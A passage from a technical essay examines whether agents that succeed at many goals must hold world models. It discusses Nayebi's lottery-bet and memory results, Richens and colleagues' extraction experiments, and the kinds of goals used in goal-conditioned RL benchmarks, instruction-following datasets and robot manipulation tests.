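Even perfect answers to these bets can leave the probabilities undetermined. In Nayebi's proof, the environment starts in one of two hidden states that look the same, and the agent's actions have no effect. This is like a box with a lamp that turns either red or green on the next step and then stays that colour for ever. The lamp turns red with probability r, greater than one half. In every test, the best answer is yes if "red throughout" is among the listed results, and no otherwise.

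These answers are the same whether r is 0.6 or 0.9, so an observer who sees only the answers cannot tell the two boxes apart. Wide margins don't help, since r = 0.9 gives a margin of 0.4 on every test that separates the colours. The tests are too coarse, because none has a switching point between 0.6 and 0.9.

Nayebi's remedy is to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning, and to repeat the choice with K lotteries whose chances are evenly spaced between 0 and 1. The estimate of the event's probability is the average, over the lotteries, of the agent's probability of betting on the event. Its mean squared error is at most

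2δ̄ + 1/(4K²).

With ten lotteries, the typical error is at most 0.05 if every choice is perfect, but it can be as much as 0.15 if the average failure rate is 0.01.

This bound is weaker than the one for counting goals when failure rates are low, because the error is squared. For example, the agent might again treat an event with probability 0.8 as having probability 0.6, this time when choosing between the event and lotteries with chances of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95. It wrongly prefers the lotteries at 0.65 and 0.75. These are nearly as good as the event, so it loses only 19% and 6% of its best chance, and its average failure rate is 0.025. The same mistake gives an average failure rate of 0.13 on the counting goals, where repeated attempts turn a small difference in probability into a large difference in odds. An evaluator who sees an average failure rate of 0.025 therefore needs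 to know whether it came from lotteries or counting goals to judge how large the agent's error could be.

In some environments, the probability of any test is a linear function of the probabilities of a finite set of core tests. Nayebi shows that lottery bets can also be used to recover the rules for updating the core probabilities after each action and observation in these environments. The agent must also answer the bets after a suitable set of histories, so he expects this version to suit restricted settings that an observer can reset.

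#### What the agent must remember

The same reasoning leads to a result about memory. Suppose a bell rings whenever the robot is at position 5, and the robot's only other information about its position is that it starts at 1. Compare two moments at which the bell is silent. In one, the robot has just started. In the other, the bell was ringing until the robot pressed Left, so the robot must be at 4. The test is whether the bell will ring if the robot presses Right, which has probability 0 in the first case and 0.8 in the second.

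If the robot's memory does not distinguish the two histories, it must give the same answer in both. Always answering "no" is right in the first case, but in the second it succeeds 20% of the time instead of 80%, a failure rate of 0.75 relative to the best answer. The average over the two cases is 0.375, and no other way of answering does better. A robot with a lower average failure rate must therefore remember something that separates the two histories.

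Nayebi's general bound multiplies this kind of loss by the weight on pairs of histories and tests that expose the confusion. If the bell question makes up 2% of the tests for such pairs, the loss from forgetting is only 0.0075, so a robot with an average failure rate of 0.01 might not remember the bell.

He derives further results from this bound. In one of them, if the tests come in separate blocks, such as navigation and object handling, a low average failure rate limits how many important distinctions the agent's memory can lose within each block. He calls this informational modularity, although the result does not show that the memory has separate parts. The limit is inversely proportional to a block's weight in the average, so a block with 1% of the weight has a limit 100 times looser than if it were tested on its own.

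Another corollary concerns two agents whose average failure rates approach zero on the same tests. If each agent's memory keeps only the distinctions that the wide-margin tests require, and the tests cover all of those distinctions, the two memories are equivalent up to relabelling. Changing the tests can change what both agents must remember. Nayebi states that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish states that its goals never test.

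### Recovering a model from uneven agents

Richens and colleagues tested whether their extraction procedure still works when the worst-case premise fails. The environment was randomly generated, with 20 states, 5 actions and at most five possible outcomes for each action in any state. They trained ten agents at each of eleven amounts of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions. They then applied Algorithm 2, the procedure based on run goals, at ten goal depths from 10 to 600. The table gives the mean error in the extracted transition probabilities for some of these settings.

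| Training steps | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 200 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 | 0.031 |

The mean error was 0.171 in the least favourable setting and 0.031 in the most favourable. At every amount of training and every depth, the agents had a failure rate of 1 on some goals, so Theorem 1 gave no guarantee for any of the agents.

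The first of these figures suggests that the agents with the least experience revealed little more than a table of zeros would. An action's outcome probabilities add up to 1, and it has at most five possible outcomes, so the possible transitions have an average probability of at least 0.2. If the mean error covers only those transitions, a table of zeros would have a mean error of at least 0.2. The paper describes the average as covering all 2,000 triples, but a table of zeros would then have a mean error of only 0.05, which makes errors of 0.15 or more hard to explain.

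An agent can fail completely on some goals and still have a fairly accurate model, because long runs magnify small errors. Suppose a transition has probability 0.3 and the agent believes it is 0.35. If the agent has to bet on either 41 successes in a row or 100 failures in a row, it bets on the successes, which are actually about a million times less likely. Its failure rate on this goal is practically 1, although its belief is off by only 0.05.

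#### Where the model came from

The agents in this experiment were built with a world model. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from experience and planned with those estimates. To choose its first action on a run goal, it compared the probabilities of the two runs under its model. Algorithm 2 had no access to the model, but it observed choices that the agents had calculated directly from the model.

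Complete failure on some goals did little damage to the extraction because the agents in the experiment still always chose the better branch according to their own models. Richens and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that Theorem 1 still holds if the agent is competent by the standards of its own model instead of the real environment. The procedure then recovers the agent's model, whether or not that model is right.

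Most of the remaining error at large depths probably came from the agents' limited experience. With 10,000 steps spread evenly over 100 state-action pairs, an agent tries each action about 100 times in each state. An estimate of a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries is off by about 0.032 on average, and the mean error in the experiment was 0.031. With 2,000 steps, the expected error is 0.070 and the observed error was 0.072. Deeper goals let the observer recover the agent's model more precisely, but increasing the depth beyond about 200 brought almost no further improvement.

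The paper emphasises a different pattern, based on the greatest goal depth at which each agent's average failure rate stayed at or below 0.04. The mean error fell roughly as one over the square root of that depth. This resembles the rate in Theorem 1, but agents with more experience had both more accurate models and lower failure rates at any given depth. The pattern therefore shows that competence at deep goals and accurate models went together in these agents, but not that the goals had any part in producing the models.

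The agents learned from random actions and were first given goals during the test. The experiment is good evidence that recovery can work even when agents do better on some goals than others, at least when the failures come from an imprecise model rather than poor planning. It is not evidence that training on ordinary goals would produce a model in an agent that did not already have one.

#### Which goals the average covered

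The average failure rate in the experiment also covers only the goals that Algorithm 2 gave the agent. The algorithm stops as soon as the agent switches branches, so the agent's choices determine which goals count towards its average.

Suppose again that a transition has probability 0.3, and the algorithm compares ever longer runs of successes with 100 failures in a row, which makes the goal depth 201. The run of successes is more likely for lengths up to 29. An agent that believes the probability is 0.35 keeps choosing successes until the run reaches 42. It chooses wrongly on the 12 goals with runs of 30 to 41, out of 43 goals tested, and its average failure rate is 0.26.

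An agent that believes the probability is 0.25 is wrong by the same amount, but it switches to the failures at a run of 21. The algorithm stops there, after 22 goals, and the agent gets only the last one wrong. The algorithm does not test runs of 22 to 29, which this agent would also get wrong. The average failure rate is 0.045, less than a fifth of the other agent's and close to the 0.04 that Richens and colleagues used as their standard of competence.

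## The goals used in goal-conditioned reinforcement learning

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning trains one policy to pursue many goals. Researchers prefer goals that a program can generate in bulk and check automatically, and they rarely choose goals to test what an agent knows about transition probabilities. Most goals are target states, some are logical formulas about places to visit or avoid, and others come from large collections of generated tasks. The four tests of final failure, commitment, coverage and resolution help show how much these goals could reveal about an environment.

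### Target states and positions

*Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research* (Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues, 2024) introduced JaxGCRL, a benchmark of eight simulated environments in which an agent can take 10 million steps in about ten minutes. The goals are mostly positions. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm must bring its fingertip to a random point in a disk. In Ant, a four-legged robot must walk to a random point on a circle around its starting position. In Half Cheetah, a two-legged runner has only two goals, one on each side of its start.

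*Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) defines success in Ant as bringing the robot's torso within 0.5 units of the target. A circle contains infinitely many points, but this tolerance makes neighbouring ones equivalent as targets. A circle with a radius of 10 units would fit only about 60 non-overlapping targets, all requiring the same gait in different directions. Another task puts the same robot in a U-shaped maze with six possible target cells.

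In JaxGCRL, the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step it spends near the target and 0 for every other step. It succeeds if it comes near the target at least once during the episode. Bortkiewicz and colleagues also record how long it stays near the target.

*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) defines a goal as a complete state of the environment, including the robot's joint angles and the positions of the objects around it. Agents learn offline from recorded trajectories, with the objective of getting from any state to any other in as few steps as possible. OGBench has 85 datasets, and each task has five predefined pairs of start and goal, which the test program varies slightly. An episode ends as soon as the agent reaches the goal, and the score is the average success rate over the five pairs.

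Some researchers use an even smaller goal family. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) reports results on 50 OGBench tasks, five in each of ten domains. These tasks come from a variant of the benchmark that turns each test goal into a separate task with its own reward. An agent trained on one of them has a single objective, so it could plan perfectly with a model that is wrong about everything that doesn't affect that objective.

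#### Discounting as a deadline

Both benchmarks discount rewards, so every target has a mild form of final failure. The discounted value of arriving after t steps, γᵗ, is also the probability that an episode is still running after t steps if it has a 1 − γ chance of ending after each one. The agent therefore behaves as if it faced a random deadline, which comes after 100 steps on average if γ is 0.99. Bortkiewicz and colleagues use the same idea to define an action's value as the probability that the agent is at the goal after a random number of steps.

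As in the corridor example, a deadline doesn't make a robot's choices depend on the probabilities if there is only one sensible route. The same is true on an open plane if walking straight towards the target is always fastest. The robot's value estimates may still depend on the probabilities, which is why Letcher and colleagues could recover so much from goals of this kind.

In one JaxGCRL environment, Ant Push, the robot has to move a box out of its way, and pushing the box in the wrong direction makes the task permanently impossible. The environment therefore isn't communicating, so Theorem 1 doesn't cover it.

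#### Environments without chance

Target states reveal more when the environment is deterministic. Park and colleagues note that most earlier benchmark tasks have deterministic dynamics, and only three of the eight environment types in OGBench include tasks with random outcomes. If the corridor's buttons never failed, the robot's presses would show which way each button moves it. An observer who also knew that each press moves the robot one position would then have almost the whole model.

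The presses would still give no information about actions the robot has no reason to take. Suppose the corridor had a third button that always sent the robot back to position 1. A robot starting from position 3 with targets at 4 and 5 would never press it, whether it led to position 1, led to position 2 or did nothing. Learning what the button does from the robot's presses would require a goal for which pressing it is the best choice.

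### Goals that the agent reached by accident

An agent that gets a reward only at its target learns very little from attempts that miss. Researchers often deal with this by relabelling, a technique from the 1990s now known as hindsight experience replay. Suppose the robot at position 3 is trying to reach position 5, but one of its two presses fails and it ends at 4. The training program stores the attempt again with position 4 as the goal, which makes it a successful example of reaching 4.

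Bortkiewicz and colleagues relabel goals in two ways. For standard algorithms, they replace the goal with the state at the end of the trajectory. For contrastive reinforcement learning, they take a state and action from a trajectory and use a later state from the same trajectory as the goal. The agent learns to tell these later states from states that followed other actions. A trajectory of 1,000 steps contains about 500,000 pairs of a state and a later one, so relabelling produces many goals without collecting more data. Relabelling improved both standard algorithms they tested, and the contrastive method performed best overall.

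These goals have the same form, however, and they include only states that the agent has reached. Relabelling with states also can't produce a counting goal, because the robot's final position doesn't show how often Right worked along the way. Bortkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that their approach makes it hard to define goals that don't correspond to a single state.

Relabelling can also hide risk. Suppose the robot tries 100 times to reach its target across a weak plank, which holds 30 times and drops the robot into a pit the other 70. If the program replaces every goal with the final state, the 30 crossings become successful examples of reaching the target, and the 70 falls become successful examples of reaching the pit. The plank holds in every example where the target is the goal, so an agent trained only on these examples would act as if the plank never breaks.

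Keeping some failed attempts with their original goal reduces this error. In principle, contrastive training avoids it, because it compares how often different states follow the same action. The 70 falls therefore lower the estimated chance of reaching the target.

### What goal-directed data leave out

Relabelling changes the goal attached to an action but not the action itself. If the robot always pressed Right at position 3, no relabelled trajectory would show it pressing Left there. *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) studies this limitation in programs that explicitly learn to predict an environment from recorded behaviour.

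They show that a predictor can be perfect on such recordings without having learned what actions do. Suppose the buttons are reliable and every recording comes from a robot on its way to position 5. A predictor that ignores the button and always forecasts a move to the right makes no errors on this data, but it is wrong about Left. The recordings contain only the actions the robot chose to reach its goal, so they don't determine the effects of the others.

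#### How the benchmark works

AnyGoal starts from four existing tasks: moving between two rooms through a narrow slot, pushing a T-shaped block into a target pose, inserting a peg, and moving a cube with a robot arm. Nam and colleagues created eight variants with the same physics but different goals, and recorded 400 episodes of each. In Avoid-T, for instance, the agent must reach a corner without touching the block. In Stack-T, it must push the block onto the target with the opposite rotation, and in Push-T Antigoal it must push the block away from the target.

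The variants combine familiar positions and actions in unfamiliar ways. To confirm that each value was familiar on its own, Nam and colleagues compared each factor, such as the block's position or the agent's action, with the original training data. Almost all the values had to lie within the range of the training data, and at least 95% had to lie where those data were reasonably common. Every variant passed both checks.

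Five of the eight predictors tested learn from images, and the other three receive the true positions and angles directly. All eight trained only on the original tasks. A planner then used each predictor to search for action sequences, looking 25 steps ahead. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which the planner succeeded with two image-based predictors, LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, and with the state-based predictor that shares LeWorldModel's design.

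| Task | LeWorldModel | DINO-WM | State-based predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T (original) | 84.7 | 74.0 | 92.7 |
| Avoid-T | 27.3 | 11.3 | 100.0 |
| Stack-T | 46.0 | 40.7 | 70.7 |
| Push-T Antigoal | 56.7 | 42.0 | 81.3 |
| Insert-Peg (original) | 26.7 | 35.3 | 74.0 |
| Extract-Peg | 6.0 | 11.3 | 16.7 |

The state-based predictor handled Avoid-T perfectly, so the two image-based predictors probably failed there because of how they process images, not because the recordings lack information about how the agent moves. Even the state-based predictors did worse on variants that involve pushing or gripping an object. For example, the planner's success rate fell from 74% to 17% when it had to take the peg out instead of putting it in.

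#### How much the results show

The state-based predictor's error on Stack-T was 476 times its error on Push-T, but it was still only about 0.002 because the Push-T error was 0.000005. Planning success is also an unreliable measure of a predictor's accuracy. In Cube-Hop, where the arm moves without touching the cube, the same design made errors 14 times as large as on the original task, yet the planner's success rate rose from 30% to 95%. Some variants are easier or harder than the original tasks. A comparison with predictors trained on the variants would separate the difficulty of a task from the limits of the training data.

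In a more direct experiment, Nam and colleagues held the state fixed, replaced the action with alternatives, and measured how much the predictor's internal representation changed. It changed less in regions where the expert's goal strongly constrained its behaviour, such as when the agent is still approaching the block in Push-T. This suggests that the predictor partly relied on the expert's usual behaviour instead of the supplied action. They note that a small change doesn't prove that a prediction is wrong.

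The experiments concern predictors, not goal-conditioned policies, so they don't contradict Theorem 1. An agent that mastered the theorem's goals would have to know the effects of the actions those goals depend on, however it learned them. But the experiments suggest that recordings of behaviour directed at one goal are a poor source of knowledge about those effects.

The data may not need to cover every combination, though. Nam and colleagues give a condition under which a predictor is also correct on combinations missing from the data. Suppose the corridor has a lamp that doesn't affect the robot's movement, and the recordings include Right at position 3 only when the lamp is off. A predictor that has learned that movement depends only on position and button will also be correct when the lamp is on. The condition requires the predictor to have learned this structure correctly, and Nam and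 colleagues don't claim that expert recordings alone are enough for that.

Researchers can also collect data with more varied actions, but this makes it harder for current methods to learn to reach goals. OGBench includes recordings in which an ant-like robot changes direction at random every ten steps. HIQL, a method that plans on two levels, reached 96% success in a medium-sized maze when trained on recordings of goal-directed movement, but 37% when trained on the random recordings. In a larger maze, the success rates were 91% and 4%.

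### Goals written in temporal logic

Some agents accept goals in linear temporal logic, the language Richens and colleagues use for their theorem. They write that work on such agents "maps precisely onto the setting we study" and suggest extracting world models from these agents. But the formulas researchers typically give these agents are much less informative than either-or goals.

The method in *DeepLTL* (2024) trains a policy to satisfy formulas that it has not seen before. The evaluation samples some formulas at random from two families and adds more complicated ones written for particular environments:

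- *Sequences.* The agent must eventually reach one region, then a second, then a third. The goal depth is 3 and there is only one alternative.
- *Reach and avoid.* The agent must reach one region without first entering another, and then do the same with a different pair of regions.
- *Complex formulas.* In an environment called LetterWorld, the agent must reach h and then i. If it enters a, b, c or d before reaching h, it must also visit e, f and g in that order.

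Nine letters can form 9 × 8 × 7 = 504 sequences of three different letters. In a communicating environment, the rotating robot from the earlier section would complete all of them without knowing where any letter is. *DeepLTL* also reports the average number of steps an agent takes. This measure penalises aimless movement but, like a deadline, doesn't by itself require the agent to know any probabilities.

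Reach-and-avoid formulas make failure final because the agent can't undo a visit to a forbidden region. In the corridor, the goal "reach position 5 without first entering position 1" would satisfy this test. A robot starting at 3 would press Right whether Right worked 80% or 30% of the time. The probabilities would affect its choice only if it faced a tradeoff, such as between a short path past the forbidden region and a longer one away from it.

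The LetterWorld formula does offer such a choice, because the agent can either enter *a* and accept the extra visits or go around it. If the agent's moves are reliable, however, the better option depends only on the distances.

*DeepLTL* also covers formulas about recurrence, such as returning to a region again and again, and persistence, such as eventually staying in a region for ever. The rotating robot achieves the recurrence example in any communicating environment. In the corridor, a robot that keeps pressing Right eventually stays at position 5, whatever the chance that Right works.

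None of these example formulas counts how often an action succeeds, specifies an action's immediate result, or commits the agent to a branch with its first action. Temporal logic can express all three, although formulas that count are very long. To use the extraction procedure of Richens and colleagues, a researcher would have to let formulas refer to actions and then check that the agent does well on counting goals or run goals, since high scores on sequences of places wouldn't show that it does.

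### Many tasks, few facts

A large set of goals may still lack variety in the theorem's sense. In one OGBench task, a version of the puzzle *Lights Out*, a robot arm presses buttons on a grid. Each press changes the colour of that button and its neighbours, and the goal is a pattern of colours. The largest grid has 24 buttons, so it has 2²⁴ (16,777,216) possible patterns.

Pressing a button twice has no effect, and the order of presses doesn't matter, so the agent only has to work out which buttons to press once. On the largest grid, every pattern requires a different set of buttons. Those millions of decisions depend on 24 facts about which buttons change when the agent presses each one. These facts are certain, so the agent doesn't need to estimate probabilities to reach the goals.

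Even so, the task is hard for current methods. The best of the six methods that Park and colleagues tested scored 95% on a grid of 9 buttons, 26% on 16 buttons and 14% on 20. An agent can know the facts about the buttons and still score poorly, because it also has to combine those facts and control the arm.

#### Goals with alternatives

Generated task spaces can be even larger. In XLand, a collection of generated 3D worlds that DeepMind introduced in 2021, goals combine alternatives, each made up of simple conditions such as being near a particular object. With 100 conditions, there are 4,950 pairs and about 12 million possible goals that have two different pairs as alternatives.

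These goals resemble either-or goals, since the agent may have to decide which alternative to pursue. But if it always starts in the same situation and must choose one alternative at the outset, it could choose correctly in all 12 million cases by ranking the 4,950 pairs from easiest to hardest. As with goals about the next step, the ranking wouldn't show how likely any pair was to succeed.

If a goal let the agent change its mind, ranking the alternatives would not be enough, because the best first move might keep both open. However, the agent's behaviour would be harder to interpret than under an either-or goal, which commits it to one alternative. An observer who saw the agent walk towards one object would not know whether it had rejected the other or postponed the choice.

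XLand varies its worlds as well as its goals. An agent that does well in many worlds must adapt to each one, but that might require only locating the objects and finding a path to them. Theorem 1 concerns the transition probabilities of one environment, so changing the map from task to task does not make up for the lack of goals that act as bets on those probabilities.

### A short risky route and a long safe one

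Ordinary goals can depend on transition probabilities if the environment contains a hazard. Suppose the robot can reach its target by crossing the weak plank, which takes 2 steps and succeeds with probability p, or by a safe route, which takes 22 steps. If the plank breaks, the robot falls into a pit and never gets out. (A pit that took a very long time to climb out of would give almost the same result in a communicating environment.)

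With a discount factor of 0.99, the plank is worth 0.99²p and the safe route is worth 0.99²². A perfect robot therefore crosses the plank if p is above 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818. Its choice of route depends on p even though the goal doesn't specify any action, because the robot can't try again after failing.

One such choice leaves a wide range of possible values for p. If the robot takes the safe route, p could be anywhere from 0 to 0.818, and if it crosses the plank, anywhere from 0.818 to 1. An observer also has to know the discount factor and the lengths of both routes to find the threshold, as the table shows.

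| Steps saved by the plank | Threshold for p, γ = 0.99 | Threshold for p, γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.951 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 0.818 | 0.980 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 0.905 |

#### Many targets beyond the same hazard

Targets at different distances can narrow the range. Suppose the robot has 100 targets, for which the plank saves 1 step, 2 steps and so on up to 100. With a discount factor of 0.99, the thresholds run from 0.99 down to 0.366 and are never more than 0.01 apart. A perfect robot's choices would then reveal p to within 0.005 anywhere in that range. An observer could get similar thresholds from fewer targets by starting the robot at various distances from the plank. Goals about positions can therefore pass all four tests for a transition if the environment has the right layout and the robot is nearly perfect.

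An imperfect robot reveals much less about p. Suppose p is 0.8 and the robot always gets at least 90% of the best possible discounted return. It could start using the plank when doing so saves anywhere from 12 to 33 steps, so estimating p from the switching point would give a value between 0.72 and 0.89. Adding more targets would not narrow this range, because a robot can treat the plank as 10% better or worse than it is without losing more than about 10% of its return. With counting goals, more attempts would narrow the range.

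The example also depends on how researchers measure success. If they count arrivals within a time limit and ignore how long they take, a limit of 22 steps or more makes the safe route best for every p below 1. A shorter limit makes the plank the only way to succeed, so it is best for every p above 0. Either way, the robot's choice doesn't narrow down p between 0 and 1. OGBench uses discounting in its training objective but scores agents on whether they reach the goal, so the best route under the training objective may not get the best score.

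#### Hazards in current benchmarks

OGBench has a maze with teleporters that involves this kind of choice. An agent that enters a black hole comes out of one of three white holes at random, and one is a dead end. Park and colleagues included the maze to test whether agents can account for bad luck instead of planning as if they will be lucky.

The teleporters made a considerable difference to success rates. The table gives the rates for the six methods on recordings of goal-directed movement, in an ordinary maze and in a maze of the same size with teleporters. The agent is a moving point.

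| Method | Ordinary maze | Maze with teleporters |
|---|---|---|
| QRL | 86% | 4% |
| HIQL | 58% | 18% |
| GCIVL | 45% | 45% |
| CRL (contrastive) | 39% | 24% |
| GCIQL | 34% | 24% |
| GCBC (imitation) | 29% | 25% |

QRL, whose representation of distances between states assumes deterministic dynamics, went from the best result to the worst. Target states can therefore expose a mistaken model when the environment is random and the agent has a tempting alternative. The results don't show that the more successful agents had accurate probabilities, because an agent can avoid the black holes just by knowing that they aren't worth the risk.

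The plank example illustrates how little that might involve. Suppose a black hole either took the agent directly to its target or left it in a dead end. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a one-in-three chance of a dead end, entering would be worthwhile if it saved at least 41 steps. If it saved only 20 steps, an agent that stayed away would reveal that the chance of a dead end was above 18%, but not whether it was 19% or 90%.

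Each OGBench task also has only five start-goal pairs. If each pair led to one choice about the same black hole, the choices would provide at most five thresholds, so for some probabilities the estimate would be off by more than 0.08 even if the agent chose perfectly. More varied starts and goals would help, but a maze designed around one type of hazard would still leave most other transitions untested.

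The table below applies the four tests to each kind of goal in an environment with random outcomes, judging by the agent's choices alone.

| Kind of goal | Final failure | Commitment | Coverage | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target with one sensible route, as in Ant | Partial, through discounting | None | Which way useful actions lead | None |
| Target with a risky shortcut, as in the teleporter mazes | Yes, if the dead end is permanent | Choice of route | Transitions on the competing routes | One threshold for each difference in route length |
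| Sequence of places, as in *DeepLTL* | None without discounting or a time limit | None | None if the agent can retry for ever | None |
| Reach one region and avoid another | Yes | Only where routes compete | Transitions near the forbidden region | Usually a few thresholds |
| Colour patterns in *Lights Out* | Partial, through discounting | None needed, since the effects of buttons are certain | Which buttons each press changes | Not applicable |
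| Alternatives of simple conditions, as in XLand | Depends on the world and time limit | Weak, since the agent may change its mind | Relative difficulty of the alternatives | A ranking, not probabilities |
| Counting goals, as in Theorem 1 | Yes | First action | Every transition, given a set of goals for each | Improves with the number of attempts |

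## Instructions and prompts as goals

Many agents now take their goals in ordinary language, which can express far more goals than a list of target positions. Richens and colleagues define a class of goals as ordered sequences of sub-goals, which may concern actions as well as states, and write that this class "includes instruction following". This is right about the form of instructions. For example, "Log in, then download the invoice" is a sequence of depth 2. But Theorem 1 assumes that the agent does well on the goals in the class, and an agent can accept an instruction without being able to carry it out.

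The expressible goals are all the goals a person can give an agent in words. For an agent that reads English, they include every bet in the proof. The trained goals may cover only a small part of the expressible goals, and so may the mastered goals, which are the only ones that matter for the theorem.

Richens and colleagues illustrate their class of goals with a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer and report the fault. They explain that the robot has to weigh the two options, since finding the engineer is better if the repair is difficult. In the setting of Theorem 1, however, the robot can reach every state from every other and has no deadline, so it is certain to succeed eventually if it looks for the engineer. A perfect robot's choice therefore need not depend on the chance of a successful repair. Adding "within ten minutes" to the goal would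 make the choice depend on both options' chances of success. The choice would then show which option is likelier to succeed, but not how likely either one is.

### A bet written as a prompt

Suppose an agent books rooms through a web service on which many requests fail. A tester could give it this prompt:

> Your first action must be to press A or B. Then send 20 booking requests, each from the start page. If you pressed A, you succeed when at most 6 go through. If you pressed B, you succeed when more than 6 go through.

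This is a counting goal with 20 attempts. It takes fewer than 50 words to state in English, while temporal logic needs millions of sub-goals. If 30% of requests go through, A is the better button. The tester could change the 6 to find where the agent switches from B to A and estimate the success rate from that, as with the corridor robot.

The tester would have to rule out ways of winning that require no knowledge of the service. After pressing A, an agent could send malformed requests that are sure to fail, so the checking program must count only well-formed ones. An agent could also try the service a few times before choosing, and its choice would then reflect what it had just measured, so the prompt requires the agent to press first.

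That requirement creates its own difficulty, because an agent that has never used the service can't know how often it fails. The tester could add a log to the prompt, for example one showing that 15 of 50 earlier requests went through. A current language model could probably work out from such a log which button is better, but its choice would then reflect what it inferred from the prompt, not what it learned in training.

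For ordinary tasks on the same service, the best action rarely depends on the failure rate. If the instruction is "Book a room for Friday", the agent should keep sending requests until one goes through, whether the service works 30% or 80% of the time. The rate matters only if the agent has an alternative. Suppose a slower service never fails but takes as long as five requests to the unreliable one. The unreliable service needs 1/p requests on average, where p is the chance that a request goes through, so it is faster if p is above 0.2. The agent's choice would show only whether p is above or below 0.2.

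### What instruction data contain

Developers often teach language models to follow instructions by adding constraints that a program can check, such as a limit on the answer's length. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025), the training prompts combine requests from a public dataset with one or more of these constraints. Most experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The constraints came from 54 templates, 29 of them new and 25 from IFEval, a popular test of instruction following. If a training set used all 54, each template would appear in more than a thousand prompts on average.

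Some of these constraints look like counting goals, such as one that asks the model to mention the word "abrakadabra" at least three times. But the model controls how often it writes the word, and every word it writes is certain to appear in the answer, so meeting the constraint doesn't depend on an uncertain outcome. A program checks each constraint by inspecting the finished text, so none of them can depend on how often an outside service fails. Training on more constraints of this kind may make a model much better at following instructions without requiring it to learn any transition probability other than 0 or 1.

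Other tests of instruction following also judge written answers, including several listed in *LIFT* (2026), which introduces a newer benchmark. InFoBench breaks 500 instructions into 2,250 yes-or-no requirements, ComplexBench has 1,150 instructions with about four constraints each, and MOSAIC has 4,000 prompts with up to 20 constraints each. These collections vary the goals a great deal, but the variety is in what the answer must look like.

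Agents that use tools face outcomes they don't control, such as search results or error messages. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a language model that simulates seven kinds of environment for such agents: web pages, search, command-line terminals, software engineering, Android phones, computer operating systems, and tools connected through MCP, a standard interface. Its introduction cites Richens and colleagues as proof that general-purpose agents need world models. These environments provide many more transitions to learn, but the theorem requires informative goals for each transition. A task that specifies only an end result, and lets the agent repeat a failed step, has the same weakness as the room booking. Lu and colleagues note that web tasks often depend on a single step, such as logging in or submitting a checkout form. An agent can usually repeat a failed log-in, but submitting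 a payment twice may be costly, so the agent's choice at a checkout could depend on the odds.

### Familiar and unfamiliar constraints

Pyatkin and colleagues wanted to know whether models had learned to follow constraints in general or only the types in IFEval. They wrote 58 new constraint templates and combined them with unpublished user requests to make IFBench, a test of 300 prompts. One of the new constraints requires a response to have two declarative sentences for every question.

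By mid-2025, even some models with two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, while leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models had overfitted to IFEval's constraints. Developers sometimes trained on them deliberately. Nvidia, for example, generated training data for Nemotron-4 340B from IFEval's list of constraint types, according to the model's technical report.

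The drop in scores reflects difficulty as well as novelty, because Pyatkin and colleagues also chose the new constraints to be challenging. Their training experiments separate the two effects better. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model from the Tülu 3 family on constraints that don't overlap with those in IFBench. Its score rose from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench and from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval. Practice on one set of constraints therefore helped with another, so part of the original gap came from a lack of varied practice. But the trained model still failed more than half of IFBench.

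Several kinds of variety affected the results:

- *Number of constraints.* Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better scores than training on prompts with at most three, although the test prompts contained no more than three.
- *Range of numbers.* In some experiments, the limits in the training constraints differed from those in the test. For example, a limit on the number of sentences was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in the test. Models trained this way scored lower than models trained on the test's range. A wider range that included the test's values worked as well as the test's range, and often better.
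- *Types of constraint.* Leaving out constraints on length or keywords lowered IFEval scores the most. Leaving out those on upper and lower case, or on format, made almost no difference.

The training also changed which goal the model pursued when two conflicted. If the prompt asks for a tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word, many models write a good recipe and ignore the constraint, while the trained models tend to follow the constraint and write a poor recipe. The Tülu model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its reward depended only on the constraint, so it trained on a narrower goal than the instruction it received.

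These scores come from 2025 models, and later models may do much better on the same test. The results on training variety are more likely to last, because they compare versions of the same model.

### Robots that keep doing the trained task

A vision-language-action model is a neural network that receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Researchers often test these models on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, except for tiny shifts in where the objects start. Models that succeed more than 90% of the time on LIBERO fell to 0% under some of the changes they tested.

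When Zhou and colleagues replaced the instruction with a string of random letters, the robot still picked up the salad dressing and put it in the basket. When they removed the bottle, the robot closed its gripper where the bottle had been. The robot could also put a bowl on the stove and turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given one instruction to do both in order. A robot that masters goals of depth 1 may fail at a simple goal of depth 2.

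Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Vision Overrides Language*, kept the LIBERO scenes and wrote 50 new tasks that were feasible in them. The strongest of three models, π0.5, completed the new task in 13.2% of attempts and the original training task in 60.9%. For another model, OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 0.4% and 78.6%. OpenVLA-OFT never succeeded on one group of ten new tasks. Because those tasks were feasible, its failure rate on them was 1, and Theorem 1 gives no bound at that rate.

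Part of the problem is that the robots tend to fall back on the task they were trained on. In a separate test, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the robots had practised with, and the average success rate on the new instructions rose from 20% to 40%. The robots could therefore do more of the new tasks than they completed with that object present.

#### Knowing where the object is

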